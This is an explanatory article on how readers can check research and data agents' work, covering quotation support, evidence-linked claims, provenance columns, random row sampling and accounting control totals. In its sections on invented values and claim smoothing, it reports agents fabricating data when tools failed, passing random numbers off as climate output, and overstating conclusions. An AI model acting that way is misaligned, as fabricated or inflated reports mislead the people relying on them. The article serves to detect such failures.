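Claude Opus 5 made 401 claims that had a verbatim quotation but weren't fully supported. Of these, 347 included a detail that the quotation doesn't mention, such as the 12 weeks. Another 40 made a recommendation sound stronger than the guideline did, for example by turning "should" into "must". Nine extended advice to a wider group of patients, and five presented an association as a cause. When a detail is missing from the quotation, the reader has to spend time checking the source. An inflated recommendation is harder to notice, because the quotation covers the right topic and differs only in how strongly it is worded.

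Most of the details missing from the models' quotes were in the guideline sections the models had received. Zhang and colleagues had an AI model search those sections again for passages stating the unsupported part of each claim, and counted only passages that a program confirmed were verbatim. The search found such a passage for 316 of Claude Opus 5's 345 partly supported claims, which raised the model's share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. This suggests that Claude Opus 5 had mostly quoted too little rather than invented details. The recount may somewhat overstate support, because the program confirmed only that each passage existed, not that it supported the claim.

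Part of the problem was that the prompt asked for a short passage. When the researchers asked instead for a passage that supports every point of the claim, Claude Opus 5 rose to 54.0% and GPT-5.4 to 88.2%. Quotations across all the models became about 27% longer, but they left out less of the evidence readers needed. A user can make the same request of any agent. Results on ordinary work could still be worse, because every question in this test had an answer in the guidelines.

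### Accurate quotations in misleading answers

A quotation can fully support a wrong claim, because the source may be mistaken or out of date. One of the four guidelines dates from 2019 and another from 2026, so an agent that quotes the older one exactly could give advice that doctors have since abandoned. Zhang and colleagues stress that full support is different from clinical correctness, and that an incompletely supported claim may still be right. The reader has to judge the source separately, starting with who published it and when.

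Quotations also don't show what the agent left out. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) describes a report in which an agent concluded that one method of generating images looked more promising than the method behind the Stable Diffusion models. The report cited a paper on Emu3, a model that uses the favored method. In that paper, people preferred Emu3's images to those of SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model, but Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on an automated test. An agent could quote the human comparison exactly and in context without telling the reader about the lower score.

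To measure how common this is, Singha Roy and colleagues had one AI agent search each report's cited sources for evidence for its main conclusions and another search for evidence against them. An AI judge then rated how far each conclusion went beyond the combined evidence. On one set of research questions, the share of conclusions that were materially overstated was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

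That method can find contrary evidence only in documents the report cites. *DeepFact* (2026), a study of factual errors in such reports, also lists the failure to collect contrary evidence in the first place. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how the order of search results can cause this failure. They had two small models research 200 medical questions and scored each available study from −1 to 1 according to which side it supported. When supporting studies came first instead of opposing ones, the average score of the studies the models read changed by 0.24, although the full set of studies was the same. Either search could still lead to a report whose quotations are all accurate.

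A user can ask the agent to quote the passage that counts most strongly against each main conclusion. For the report on image generation, the agent should then quote Emu3's lower score, which the user can confirm with a text search. If the agent finds nothing, the user can't tell whether no such passage exists or the agent didn't look hard enough.

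## Reports broken into single claims, each tied to its evidence

Suppose an agent that keeps someone's household budget writes: "Your house-fund goal is $20,000, the updated report puts February's overspending down to one-off Amazon purchases, and I have emailed you the report." The user can't mark this sentence simply right or wrong, because parts of it could be true and other parts false. She can check it more easily as three atomic claims:

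1. The house-fund goal is $20,000.
2. The report attributes February's overspending to one-off Amazon purchases.
3. The agent emailed the report.

The claims come from an example in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026). The third claim, about the email, has no evidence, but a user who confirmed the goal and found the passage about Amazon could easily have accepted it too.

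### The record behind a claim

Sanayei and colleagues built Sauron, an AI system that checks other agents' work. Each claim must come with a type of evidence and a locator for finding that evidence. Sauron looks up the evidence before relying on the claim, and the type determines how to check it.

| Claim | Type of evidence | Locator | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is $20,000 | Exact value | The goal field in the saved budget | Compare the two values |
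| The report blames Amazon purchases | Interpretation | A passage in the report | Judge whether the passage supports the claim |
| The agent emailed the report | A record of the action | A source that Sauron cannot retrieve | None possible, so Sauron rejects the claim |

A program can do the first check. For the second, Sauron uses a separate AI model that sees only the claim and the passage, so that earlier reasoning doesn't influence it. Rejecting the third claim shows the user which part of the sentence to doubt, and she can then look in her inbox. The agent may still have sent the email, since the locator itself may be wrong.

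### Four types of claim in research

Research reports contain several types of claim, which need different evidence. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard called Chain-of-Evidence that covers four of them.

| Type | Example | What it must trace back to |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | "Smith et al. showed X" | A real publication whose content matches the description |
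| Number | "The method scores 87.3%" | A recorded output, such as a line in a log |
| Method | "We use a three-layer network" | The code that implements it |
| Conclusion | "It beats the baseline by 5%" | The numbers and methods it follows from, with reasoning that a reader can verify |

*Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) reduces the standard to two requirements: every claim has a recorded chain of evidence, and the chain supports the claim. A report can meet the first and fail the second, for example if a score links to the log of the wrong run.

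Google built the research agent ScientistOne to meet this standard. Before writing a paper, it drafts an outline in which every factual claim carries a tag pointing to a log line, a score or a publication. A program confirms that each tagged item exists and that the scores match. The agent then writes the text and checks the claims again, because rewording can introduce errors. Meng and colleagues audited 75 papers by five research agents, including ScientistOne. ScientistOne invented none of its 337 references, while another agent invented 21% of its references. They also compared scores and method descriptions with the code, but did not directly test the papers' conclusions.

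ScientistOne strips the tags from the finished paper, so a reader who receives only the paper has to find the evidence again. A user who wants to check an agent's report should ask the agent to leave the tags in the report or deliver them in a separate file.

### Numbers that point to a data field

An agent that copies a number into a sentence can mistype it. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes SymGen, a method that avoids this copying. The AI model writes the name of a data field, such as `visitor.city`, where the value should go. A program then replaces the name with the value, here Portland, and keeps it linked to the field. Readers can see which field a value came from by moving the cursor over it. A reference can also contain a calculation, such as a halftime score that adds up two quarters.

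The model can still point to the wrong field, but the link lets readers see the mistake. In one practice example from the user study, a summary of a basketball game credits Stephen Curry with 38 points, though he scored 37. Moving the cursor over the number shows that 38 is his team's three-point shooting percentage.

Linking claims to their evidence after the text is written works badly, because the same number often appears in several fields. When a program searched basketball summaries for values that matched the data, it chose the right field 35% to 46% of the time, while the references the models wrote themselves were right more than 99.5% of the time.

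In the user study, 60 people each checked four basketball summaries against tables of statistics. Two of the summaries had links and two did not, and each had a 50% chance of containing one wrong number, off by at most two. People took 1.98 minutes on average with links, about 20% less than the 2.50 minutes they took without them. People were no better at finding the errors with links, but they felt slightly more confident in their answers.

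The links cover only the values taken from the data, not the words around them. If a summary correctly gives Curry 37 points but calls him the top scorer when a teammate had 40, the link on 37 is accurate but the sentence is wrong. The study planted only wrong numbers, so it didn't test whether links help with errors like this.

An agent could use the same method for the $4.21 million in Husain's example by writing the figure as a reference to the query's result. Once the actual returns had loaded, rerunning the query would update the number in both the text and the notebook.

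### Unfolding a citation

A basketball score has one correct field, but a claim about research may draw on several papers that disagree. Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Gradients*, built a prototype for AI answers to scientific questions that lets a reader look into a citation a little at a time:

1. She clicks a sentence and sees the atomic claims in it.
2. She picks a claim, such as that brainstorming with AI makes ideas less diverse, and sees how many excerpts support or contradict it. The counts separate papers with evidence of their own from papers that only cite others.
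3. She reads the excerpts.
4. She opens a paper at the highlighted excerpt, next to a short explanation of how it relates to the claim.
5. If the excerpt relies on another paper, she opens excerpts from that one too.

She can stop once she has seen enough. The excerpts come from all the papers cited in the answer, because Kambhamettu and colleagues often found important evidence in papers cited for other sentences.

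Fifteen students who were used to reading scientific papers tested the prototype. Each spent ten minutes examining one claim with the prototype and ten minutes examining another with ChatDOC, a tool for asking questions about documents, which was given the same papers. The students then rewrote each claim from memory to fit the evidence. A grader who didn't know which tool they had used gave the claims rewritten after using the prototype an average score of 4.00, compared with 2.87 for ChatDOC, and also rated them more specific and more accurate. Students remembered more of the evidence with the prototype, 51% compared with 17%, but the test items came from the prototype's own list, which favored the prototype.

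Because the time was fixed, the study shows that students understood the evidence better but does not show that they checked it faster. The prototype is too slow for a real product, and the researchers had to find some of the papers by hand. The prototype searches only papers that the answer cites or that those papers cite, so if the answer cites a one-sided set of papers, the excerpts will be one-sided too.

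### Kosmos and its 102 statements

Kosmos, an AI system from Edison Scientific, ties every statement in its research reports to code or literature. In a run of up to 12 hours, it writes about 42,000 lines of code and reads about 1,500 papers. Rodriques and Hinks (2025), in the company's announcement, *Kosmos*, call the reports fully auditable because a user can trace each conclusion to particular lines of code or passages.

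In the *Kosmos* technical report, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had scientists rate 102 of the statements, taken from three reports, as supported or refuted. The raters ran their own analyses and literature searches without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The results therefore measure the statements' accuracy, not whether the links made checking easier. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

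| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

With only 19 interpretations, the true rate for that type could plausibly lie anywhere between about 36% and 77%.

Even the data-analysis statements, each backed by a notebook, were wrong about one time in seven. One reported a very strong correlation between two substances in mouse brains. The rater found only a weak correlation that could be due to chance, and concluded that Kosmos had somehow mixed up the values for some of the animals.

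Interpretations did worst, even though the raters assumed that the underlying results were correct and judged only whether each interpretation followed from them. In one refuted case, Kosmos found that the polyunsaturated share of certain membrane fats was 31.0% in mice whose bodies had cooled and 30.0% in mice kept warm, with untreated mice in between. Kosmos concluded that the shift was an adaptation to cold that could help preserve the membranes. The rater answered that such a small change might have no effect.

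Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos probably confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and Rodriques and Hinks warn that it often chases significant findings that don't matter. Interpretations are also harder to tie to evidence. A locator can lead the reader to the 31.0% and the 30.0%, but no line of code contains the inference from those numbers to an adaptation to cold. The reader has to know some biology to judge that inference.

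### Three findings re-examined

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, independently tested three findings that Kosmos produced in radiation biology. For each finding, they asked whether randomly chosen genes would have done as well.

In the successful finding, the activity of a gene called CDO1 before radiation correlated at 0.70 with how strongly a certain group of genes responded afterwards, across 16 lines of breast cancer cells. Only 0.39% of 10,000 random genes correlated as strongly. Kosmos had also proposed a second gene, OGT, as a predictor for another group, but its correlation was weak, and about a third of random genes matched it. Testing the two genes as separate claims let Nusrat and Nusrat keep the CDO1 claim and reject the one about OGT.

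The failed finding was that the activity of five genes involved in responding to DNA damage would predict how strongly radiation activates the targets of p53, a gene that helps prevent cancer. The correlation was −0.40 across only four cell lines, and 76% of the random five-gene sets gave a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative.

The third result was ambiguous. Kosmos had proposed 12 genes for predicting whether prostate cancer returns after treatment. In data on 248 patients, these genes ranked patients by risk better than about 98% of random 12-gene sets did. But 37% of the random sets had at least as large an effect on risk, so the 12 genes may only reflect something general, such as how fast the tumor grows.

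Three findings are too few to estimate an error rate. Nusrat and Nusrat also reused the data that Kosmos had analyzed, so even the CDO1 result needs a test on new data. But their comparison provides a check that links alone don't. A reader who follows a link to a notebook can confirm that a correlation is 0.70, but she can't tell from that how unusual such a correlation is among thousands of genes.

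### Lost context and joint conclusions

Splitting a sentence can introduce errors. If a drug reduced strokes by 12% among patients over 70, "the drug reduced strokes by 12%" is an atomic claim but too broad. Mitchener and colleagues had a similar problem. Some of the statements they extracted were unclear on their own, and they had to clarify these or add information before the raters could judge them.

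*DeepFact* avoids the problem by keeping each sentence whole and judging it in the context of the full report. But if any part of a sentence fails, the whole sentence fails, and the reader has to work out which part was wrong. An agent can still split sentences if it includes the qualifications (such as "among patients over 70") in every claim and shows where to find the original sentence.

Some conclusions depend on several claims together. In the household budget, the Amazon total is $1,147 in the saved report but $1,832.48 in the account data. Each figure is where its locator points, so the mistake appears only when someone compares them. The record for a conclusion should therefore list the claims it depends on, as Sauron does in the receipt it attaches to each verdict. If one of those claims turns out to be false, the reader can see at once which conclusions are in doubt.

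Such conclusions are also easy to get wrong. If a conclusion rests on five claims that each have an 85% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all five are right only 44% of the time. Even then, the conclusion might not follow from them. Kosmos builds each of its main findings from about 25 claims.

### Choosing which claims to check

A Kosmos report contains three or four such findings, so it has 75 to 100 claims. Few readers will check them all, and checking only a few is less informative for a long report than for a short one. Bańka and Chudziak (2026) calculate the difference in *More Claims, Less Evidence*. Suppose a report has a 50% chance of having no errors and a 50% chance of containing two false claims, and a reader checks five claims at random without finding a mistake. If the report has 10 claims, a faulty one would pass this check 22% of the time, so the reader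 can be 82% sure that hers has no errors. If it has 80 claims, a faulty one would pass 88% of the time, so she can be only 53% sure.

To be at least 80% sure, she has to check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. At 15 minutes each, 40 checks take ten hours. An agent that pads a report with true but trivial claims therefore makes its errors harder to find, even if it doesn't intend to hide them.

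The calculation assumes that every check gives the right answer, which is optimistic. In *DeepFact*, specialists with PhD-level training judged test claims in their own fields and got only 60.8% of them right. But claims often share evidence, which reduces the work of checking them. Sauron groups such claims, so one lookup of the account data checks both the Amazon total and whether the agent consulted the account.

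Bańka and Chudziak also treat all claims as equally important, though they acknowledge that real claims differ in importance. Readers can save the most work by using those differences to decide what to check. Fact-checkers, who can't check everything either, often start with the most harmful claims, according to *Attacks by Content* (2025). *DeepFact* similarly selects claims by their importance to the report and their risk of being wrong.

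Suppose the reader's decision depends on 10 of the 80 claims. She only needs to check those 10, whereas a random sample of 10 would include only one or two of them. If the agent doubles the report's length without changing the argument, she still has only 10 to check. The other claims remain unverified, so she should check any of them before reusing it for another purpose.

She can ask the agent to list, under each main conclusion, the claims that would overturn it if they were false. But the agent may leave out assumptions it made implicitly, so she should first write down what her decision depends on, then compare the two lists. The Kosmos ratings suggest that, among claims that matter equally, she should start with the interpretations, which were wrong far more often than the statements about data or literature.

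## Datasets in which every row records its origin

An agent that builds a table of 800 robotics companies, with five facts about each, makes 4,000 claims. Without sources, a reader has to search for the company again to check even one of them. If each row records where its facts came from, the reader can check a random sample of rows and calculate how high the whole table's error rate could be.

### Where a value came from and why its row is there

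Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what happened to it afterwards. Many people use "lineage" as a synonym, but *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) also explains a narrower meaning, in which the lineage of a row in a result is all the source rows that contributed to it. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) introduced the distinction between where-provenance, which is the exact place a value came from, and why-provenance, which is the source data that put the row in the result.

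Cheney and colleagues use the example of a travel website with one table of agencies and another of tours. A query for agencies that offer boat tours returns HarborCruz and its phone number, 831-3000. The number's where-provenance is a single cell in the agency table. The row's why-provenance is HarborCruz's entry in that table together with its boat tour to Monterey, because the query returns the row only if both entries exist. Someone can therefore trace a wrong phone number to the agency table, and a boat tour that HarborCruz doesn't offer to the tour table.

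In the table of companies, the where-provenance of a headcount might be a sentence in an annual report. The row's why-provenance is the evidence that the company meets the table's conditions, such as building robots in Europe and employing at least 50 people. A link to the source of the headcount may not show that the company builds robots.

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, published PROV, a general model for recording where data came from. It links entities (such as a web page or a table cell), activities (such as extracting a number) and agents, which in PROV can be people, organizations or software. A PROV record can show which saved page a cell was extracted from and which AI system extracted it. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) recommends PROV for earth-science data that AI agents will use. For a table of companies, a few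 extra columns can hold the same information.

### A record for each cell

The record for one invented company's headcount might look like this:

| Column | Example | What it lets a checker do |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 240 employees | |
| Source address | Link to the 2025 annual report, page 14 | Find the evidence |
| Saved copy | A stored PDF of the report | See what the agent saw, even if the page changes |
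| Retrieval date | November 3, 2026 | Judge whether the value is out of date |
| Supporting passage | "At year-end the group had 240 employees" | Compare the value with the source |
| Extraction step | Report reader, version 3 | Find other values from the same step |
| Later edits | Corrected from 204 on November 5 | See who or what changed the value, and why |
| Status | Read | Separate values read in a source from calculated, inferred and missing ones |

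The status column is necessary because a reader who sees an empty source field can't tell whether the agent calculated the value, guessed it or forgot to record where it came from. A calculated value has no source mark under the formal definition in *Provenance Traces* (2008), while a copied value keeps the mark of its source.

Users can write these requirements into the agent's instructions. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a collection of datasets, told its agents not to fill fields from prior knowledge. They had to quote the key sentence and give its location, and to state what was missing instead of inferring it.

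A row often needs more than one source. *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) tests agents on building tables from Korean websites. One task asks for every low-cost airline in Korea, with its parent company, launch year, main hub and current fleet size. The fleet size isn't on the page that lists the airlines. In 201 of the 228 tables, at least one column needs a source other than the main list. If a row has five facts and one link, a checker may open the link and find only two of them. The agent can avoid this by listing each cell's source on its own line in a second sheet, which also keeps the main table readable.

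A cell with a genuine quotation can still be incomplete. *CroissantMiner* (2026) describes a system that extracts facts about machine-learning datasets from their documentation. For one dataset, the system gave the collection method as web scraping, with a quotation that named the websites. The full answer also included collection by software and by a human curator. For any cell that should contain a list, the checker therefore has to read beyond the quoted passage. Empty cells also need checking, because in a sample of 30 errors by another version of the system, 15 were fields it left empty although the documentation had the answer.

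### Invented values

Agents sometimes fill gaps with invented values. Kuznetsov and colleagues catalog 28 incidents from four AI systems that they built for climate and earth science. When a download failed, agents generated random numbers and gave them names that made them look like climate model output. In another run, every route to an archive required payment, and the agent made up the data it couldn't download. During early development, the researchers also found invented tables that cited real datasets as their source. The catalog doesn't show how often such incidents occur.

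Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately made tools fail in 2,100 runs with four models, including DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and measured how often the agents fabricated answers. When the computer refused access to a file, agents admitted failure in 78.1% of runs and fabricated an answer in 15.3%. When a tool returned incomplete data without a warning, they fabricated an answer in 38.3% of runs. One agent received only half of the rows, added them up, and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750. The paper counts any wrong or unsupported value stated as fact as fabricated, which includes cases where the agent didn't notice that data was missing.

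*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) also counts cases where a model treats missing data as zero or "none". In the table of companies, a failed patent search would then appear as "0 patents", which looks like a finding. The status column should therefore distinguish between a true zero, a value the agent could not find, and a source it could not open.

Kuznetsov and colleagues responded with strict rules. Their software now stops an agent that passes off random numbers as data, and a tool that can't reach its source must report the failure and name what is missing. "Unknown" is a permitted answer. They also call for a provenance label on every quantitative claim, after an agent stated that an inland city was about 392 kilometers from the coast, although none of its data included that distance.

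But an agent that invents a number can also label it "read", so a program should search the saved copy for the supporting passage and confirm that the passage contains the value. When Kaynar and colleagues added a monitoring system that, among other things, checks answers against the tools' output, fabrication fell from 17.3% of runs to 10.8%. Such a check can still miss a total like the $32,000, because the agent added up real rows correctly.

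### Checking a random sample

If a share *e* of a table's rows is wrong, 60 randomly drawn rows are all right with probability (1 − *e*)⁶⁰. When *e* is 5%, this is about 4.6%. A table with an error rate of 5% or more would therefore produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty. In this sense, a reader who finds no errors in 60 randomly drawn rows can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%.

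For a sample of *n* rows, the limit is the value of *e* at which (1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *e*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *e* is small, ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e*, so *e* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean sample of 60 rows gives a limit of 5%, and lowering it to 1% takes a clean sample of 300.

If a sample of 60 rows contains no errors, the upper limit on the table's error rate is about 5%, whether the table has 800 rows or 80,000. However, 5% is 40 wrong rows in the smaller table and 4,000 in the larger one. If each row takes two minutes to check with its passages at hand, checking the sample takes two hours, while checking all 800 rows would take almost 27.

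The reader should draw the rows with a random number generator after the agent has delivered the table. The first 60 rows are a poor sample because they may be the best-known companies, which are the easiest to research. The rule also assumes that the reader notices every error in the sample. If she notices only 80% of the wrong rows, finding none in a sample of 60 gives an upper limit of about 6% on the table's error rate.

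A stratified sample, in which the reader divides the table into groups and samples each one separately, is better when some rows are more likely to be wrong than others. Suppose the agent read the headcount in 640 rows and inferred it in 160. A simple sample of 60 would include only about 12 inferred headcounts, and 12 clean rows give an upper limit of 22% on the error rate for that group. To lower the limit to 5%, the reader needs 60 clean rows from that group. The estimate for the whole table then weights each group's error rate by its size. If 10% of the sampled inferred rows are wrong and none of the others are, the overall estimate is 2%, because inferred rows make up a fifth of the table.

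If one of the 60 rows is wrong, the limit rises to about 7.7%. Correcting that row alone barely improves the table, because the same cause may have produced other errors. *Language-integrated provenance* (2016) notes that people commonly use where-provenance to find the source of incorrect data. If the wrong headcount came from a website that counts contractors as employees, the reader can filter the table for every value from that website. After the agent has fixed them all, the reader should draw a new sample, because the old one was taken before the corrections.

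*Self-Driving Datasets* (Jones, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes Starling, a system that built six biomedical datasets with about 6.3 million records, each with a supporting passage from a paper. Six people reviewed a sample of 50 records from each of two datasets, and the pass rates were 97.3% and 94.0%. Two AI models then reviewed samples of at least 3,000 records per dataset and rejected between 0.6% and 7.8%, depending on the dataset and the model.

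The passages also helped expose errors in databases compiled by hand. Jones and colleagues compared Starling with B3DB, a database of whether molecules can pass from the blood into the brain. They checked 1,086 molecules and read the evidence behind each disagreement. B3DB was wrong on 214 of the molecules and Starling on 20. The reviewers assumed that matching answers were correct, so they would have missed any errors the two sources shared.

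### What a sample of rows can't show

Checking a sample of a table's rows can't reveal missing ones. The two AI models rejected only 4% to 6% of the records in Starling's dataset on toxic doses, but that dataset includes just 31.5% of the molecules in an existing collection. Some of the missing molecules may not appear in any paper that Starling could read. One way to estimate how many items are missing is to compare two independent searches.

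Duplicates are also hard to find by checking a sample of rows against their sources. If a company changed its name, the agent may list it twice, with a genuine source for each name, and both rows would pass the check. A random sample of 60 rows from 800 has only about a 0.6% chance of including both, and even then the reader might not notice that they are the same company. Sorting the table by company registration number or web address is much more effective.

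A table can be misleading even when every row is accurate, if the rule for including rows is wrong. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Operating an Agent-Driven Dataset Factory*, describe a case from an AI system that published 14 datasets in three and a half days. One dataset was for predicting whether a small firm's first research grant from an American government program would lead to a larger, second-phase grant within four years. The code dropped firms that had received a later grant of unknown phase, so events after the first grant affected which firms were included, even though the documentation said that no information about outcomes did.

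The AI reviewer that approved the dataset had the full code and a description of the population, but not the full published rule. A separate AI review found the contradiction by comparing the code with that rule. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka don't know whether the first reviewer would have caught the problem if it had seen the complete rule, or how much the exclusions affect predictions.

An agent should state its inclusion rule in plain language and list the candidates it rejected, with the reason for each. The reader can then sample the rejections as well as the included rows. If the agent rejected a company for having 48 employees, she can check whether that number includes its subsidiaries. Companies that the agent never found will be missing from both the dataset and the list of rejections.

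### How agents perform on large tables

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 200 tables, such as a 533-row list of every Taylor Swift concert since 2010. People needed an average of 2.3 hours and 44 web pages per table. The best system got 5.1% of the tables completely right, and people working alone got 20%. Agents left out correct information more often than they entered wrong information. They overlooked parts of the request, gave up after one failed search, or filled gaps from memory, sometimes with invented facts.

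Newer systems make fewer errors in individual values. *SearchOS-V1* (July 2026) reported results on the same test for a team of cooperating agents. Of the values the agents entered, 83.9% were right, and they found 79.7% of the values in the correct tables. But only 59.0% of their rows were right in every cell.

In Jeong's test from June 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 92.8 out of 100 for finding the right rows but 53.7 for getting complete rows right, and 19.3% of its tables were perfect. Missing rows were a smaller problem than in *WideSearch*, perhaps because Jeong's tables cover closed sets such as the teams in a league. Free-text cells were wrong most often, and dates least often. Some errors were only differences in wording, but when an AI judge accepted these for nine of the models, their scores for complete rows rose by less than five points. The two models that searched most were among the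 weakest.

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.5, and both tests are deliberately difficult, so current agents probably do better on ordinary tables. A table as bad as these is easy to recognize, because if 41% of the rows are wrong, a random sample of five has a 93% chance of including at least one wrong row. A reader can therefore start with five random rows and go on to 60 only if all five are correct.

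### Storage, copyright and changing sources

Keeping these records is cheap. If each of the 4,000 values came from a different page and each saved page took up two megabytes, the copies would fill eight gigabytes, which fits on a small memory stick. Many values share a page, so the copies would take up less space than that. The passages add little to the cost of building the table, since Jones and colleagues put the whole cost of extraction at about $0.001 per record.

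Copyright can be a bigger obstacle than storage. The publisher of a page usually owns the rights to it, and whether a company may keep a copy or share one with the dataset depends on the license and the country. Starling's collection contains only papers whose licenses don't rule out use by AI and whose files were fairly easy to obtain. A team that can't share its copies can still publish each page's address, the retrieval date, a short quotation and a checksum, which is a code calculated from the file that will differ if the file is altered. A reader who has a copy of the file can use the checksum to confirm that it matches the team's, but can't use it to recover a page that has disappeared.

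Sources also change. A company with 240 employees in March may have 310 in November, so a checker who opens the live page could mistake an outdated value for an error. Jeong gives changeable facts an "as of" date and notes that such tables need periodic rechecking. The record should include both this date and the retrieval date, because a page that the agent opened in November 2026 may give the headcount for December 2025.

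A saved copy can also be the wrong one. One of Kuznetsov and colleagues' systems labeled its saved weather downloads by variable, years and region, but not by month. When an agent later asked for a full year, the system gave it a file that covered only June to August and reported success. The agent then used those three months as the baseline for comparing climate models. An agent should therefore record what the file contains as well as what the agent requested.

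## Control totals, reconciliations and other built-in checks

A sample of rows can't reveal the rows an agent left out, but a count or sum from another source often can. If a supplier's statement lists 412 invoices and the agent's ledger has 411, the reader knows one is missing without opening any of them. The comparison takes seconds and covers the whole file.

A control total is a count or sum that the reader knows independently and compares with the processed file. It can be a record count, an amount total or a hash total, which adds up numbers whose sum is otherwise meaningless, such as invoice numbers. A reconciliation matches two separate records of the same events and explains each difference. An invariant is a relation that must hold if the work is right, such as assets equalling liabilities plus equity. Unlike the other two, an invariant uses no outside figure, so even a completely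 invented ledger can satisfy it. Wrong work can pass all three checks, so none of them is a certificate in the strict sense.

### Four invoices and five mistakes

Suppose an agent has to enter four invoices into a ledger.

| Invoice number | Amount | Department |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 120 | Sales |
| 2002 | 340 | IT |
| 2003 | 75 | IT |
| 2004 | 465 | Sales |

The user calculated the control totals from the original invoices. There are four invoices, the amounts add up to 1,000, and the invoice numbers add up to 8,010. Sales should total 585 and IT 415. The next table shows what the ledger would contain after each of five mistakes, with the figures that expose the mistake in bold.

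| Mistake | Count | Amount total | Hash total | Sales / IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out invoice 2003 | **3** | **925** | **6,007** | 585 / **340** |
| Types 120 as 210 | 4 | **1,090** | 8,010 | **675** / 415 |
| Books 2001 and 2002 to each other's department | 4 | 1,000 | 8,010 | **805** / **195** |
| Types 120 as 210 and 465 as 375 | 4 | 1,000 | 8,010 | 585 / 415 |
| Leaves out 2003 and adds an unnumbered "adjustment" of 75 to IT | 4 | 1,000 | **6,007** | 585 / 415 |

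A total misses errors that add up to zero. Two typing errors can cancel, as in the fourth row, where one is 90 too high and the other 90 too low, but this is rare. Booking an invoice to the wrong department never changes the overall total, because one department gains what the other loses. Separate department totals catch this, but they miss a mix-up between two projects in the same department.

The size of a difference can also help the reader find its cause. If a total is 75 too low, the reader can look for an invoice of 75. If it is 90 too high, two digits may have been swapped, since 90 is a multiple of nine. Casting out nines misses this kind of error.

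Control totals work equally well on data that an agent downloads or transforms. Kaynar and colleagues' agent added up revenue from only half of the rows, an error that a row count from the source system would have exposed.

### Reconciling two records

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes reconciliation as tying two sources together, identifying the differences, and explaining or correcting them. The explanation matters because two correct records often differ. In a teaching exercise, *Step 5, Bank reconciliation (Compute · deterministic → you confirm)*, a company's books show $37,949.25 in cash at the end of the year and its bank statement shows $36,799.25. The books already account for a $2,300 deposit that the bank hasn't posted and a $1,150 check that it hasn't paid. Adding the deposit to the bank's figure and subtracting the check gives the books' figure.

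The net difference in this example happens to be $1,150, the same as the check. The check can't explain the difference on its own, because an unpaid check makes the books lower than the bank statement, and here they are higher. An agent that looked only for an item of the right size could still attribute the difference to the check, so a reader should confirm that each explanation works in the right direction as well as in the right amount.

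Two records can also agree because both leave out the same thing. One of Benchek and colleagues' tasks asked agents to reconcile a law firm's ledger of costs advanced for clients with the corresponding account in its general ledger. Both showed $0.00. Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, reported that they matched and that the account needed no adjustment. But the firm had recorded $23,500 of contract attorneys' fees as an ordinary expense when they belonged in that account. The model had found the bills but never opened the document with the rule for recording them. Comparing the two balances could not have revealed the error, but checking which account each bill belonged in could have.

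The benchmark has 160 tasks, 61 of them reconciliations. On the reconciliations, the best of nine models, Claude Fable 5, met 59.4% of the grading criteria. These scores understate what current agents do on routine bookkeeping, because Anthropic has since replaced that model and Benchek and colleagues deliberately kept the fictional companies on which earlier models did worst. The kinds of mistakes are more informative than the scores. Among 74 failures by the three best models, none came from misusing a tool, and most were errors of reasoning. In one, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. An entry for that release can still balance, so a check that debits equal credits can miss the error.

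### Double entry and other invariants

In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction affects at least two accounts, and its debits must equal its credits. Suppose a company has assets of $10,000, liabilities of $4,000 and equity of $6,000, and pays $120 for a repair. The bookkeeper reduces cash by $120 and records an expense of $120, which reduces equity. The balance sheet still balances, because assets of $9,880 equal liabilities of $4,000 plus equity of $5,880.

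If an agent deducts $120 from cash for a repair but forgets to record the expense, the two sides of the balance sheet differ by $120 and anyone can see the error. If it records the repair as new equipment instead, cash falls by $120, equipment rises by $120, and the balance sheet still balances at $10,000. Profit is $120 too high, but checking that the two sides match won't catch this.

Agents seem to choose the wrong account, an error that control totals don't catch, far more often than they get an amount wrong. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026) tested 12 models on reconstructing the entries that seven organizations had posted for cryptocurrency transactions. For a typical task, the model had to choose from 569 accounts. In 4,248 attempts, the models got an amount wrong in 198 (5%) and the most important account wrong in 1,997 (47%). Some of the accounts marked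 wrong may be defensible, because the benchmark compares each answer with the organization's own entry, which no one independently audited.

Khattab and colleagues also tested their scoring by replacing every amount in the correct entries with 999.99. The entries still balanced, because both sides were wrong by the same amount. They also earned 85% or 90% of the available points on 113 of the 118 tasks, so the benchmark needs a separate rule to reject them.

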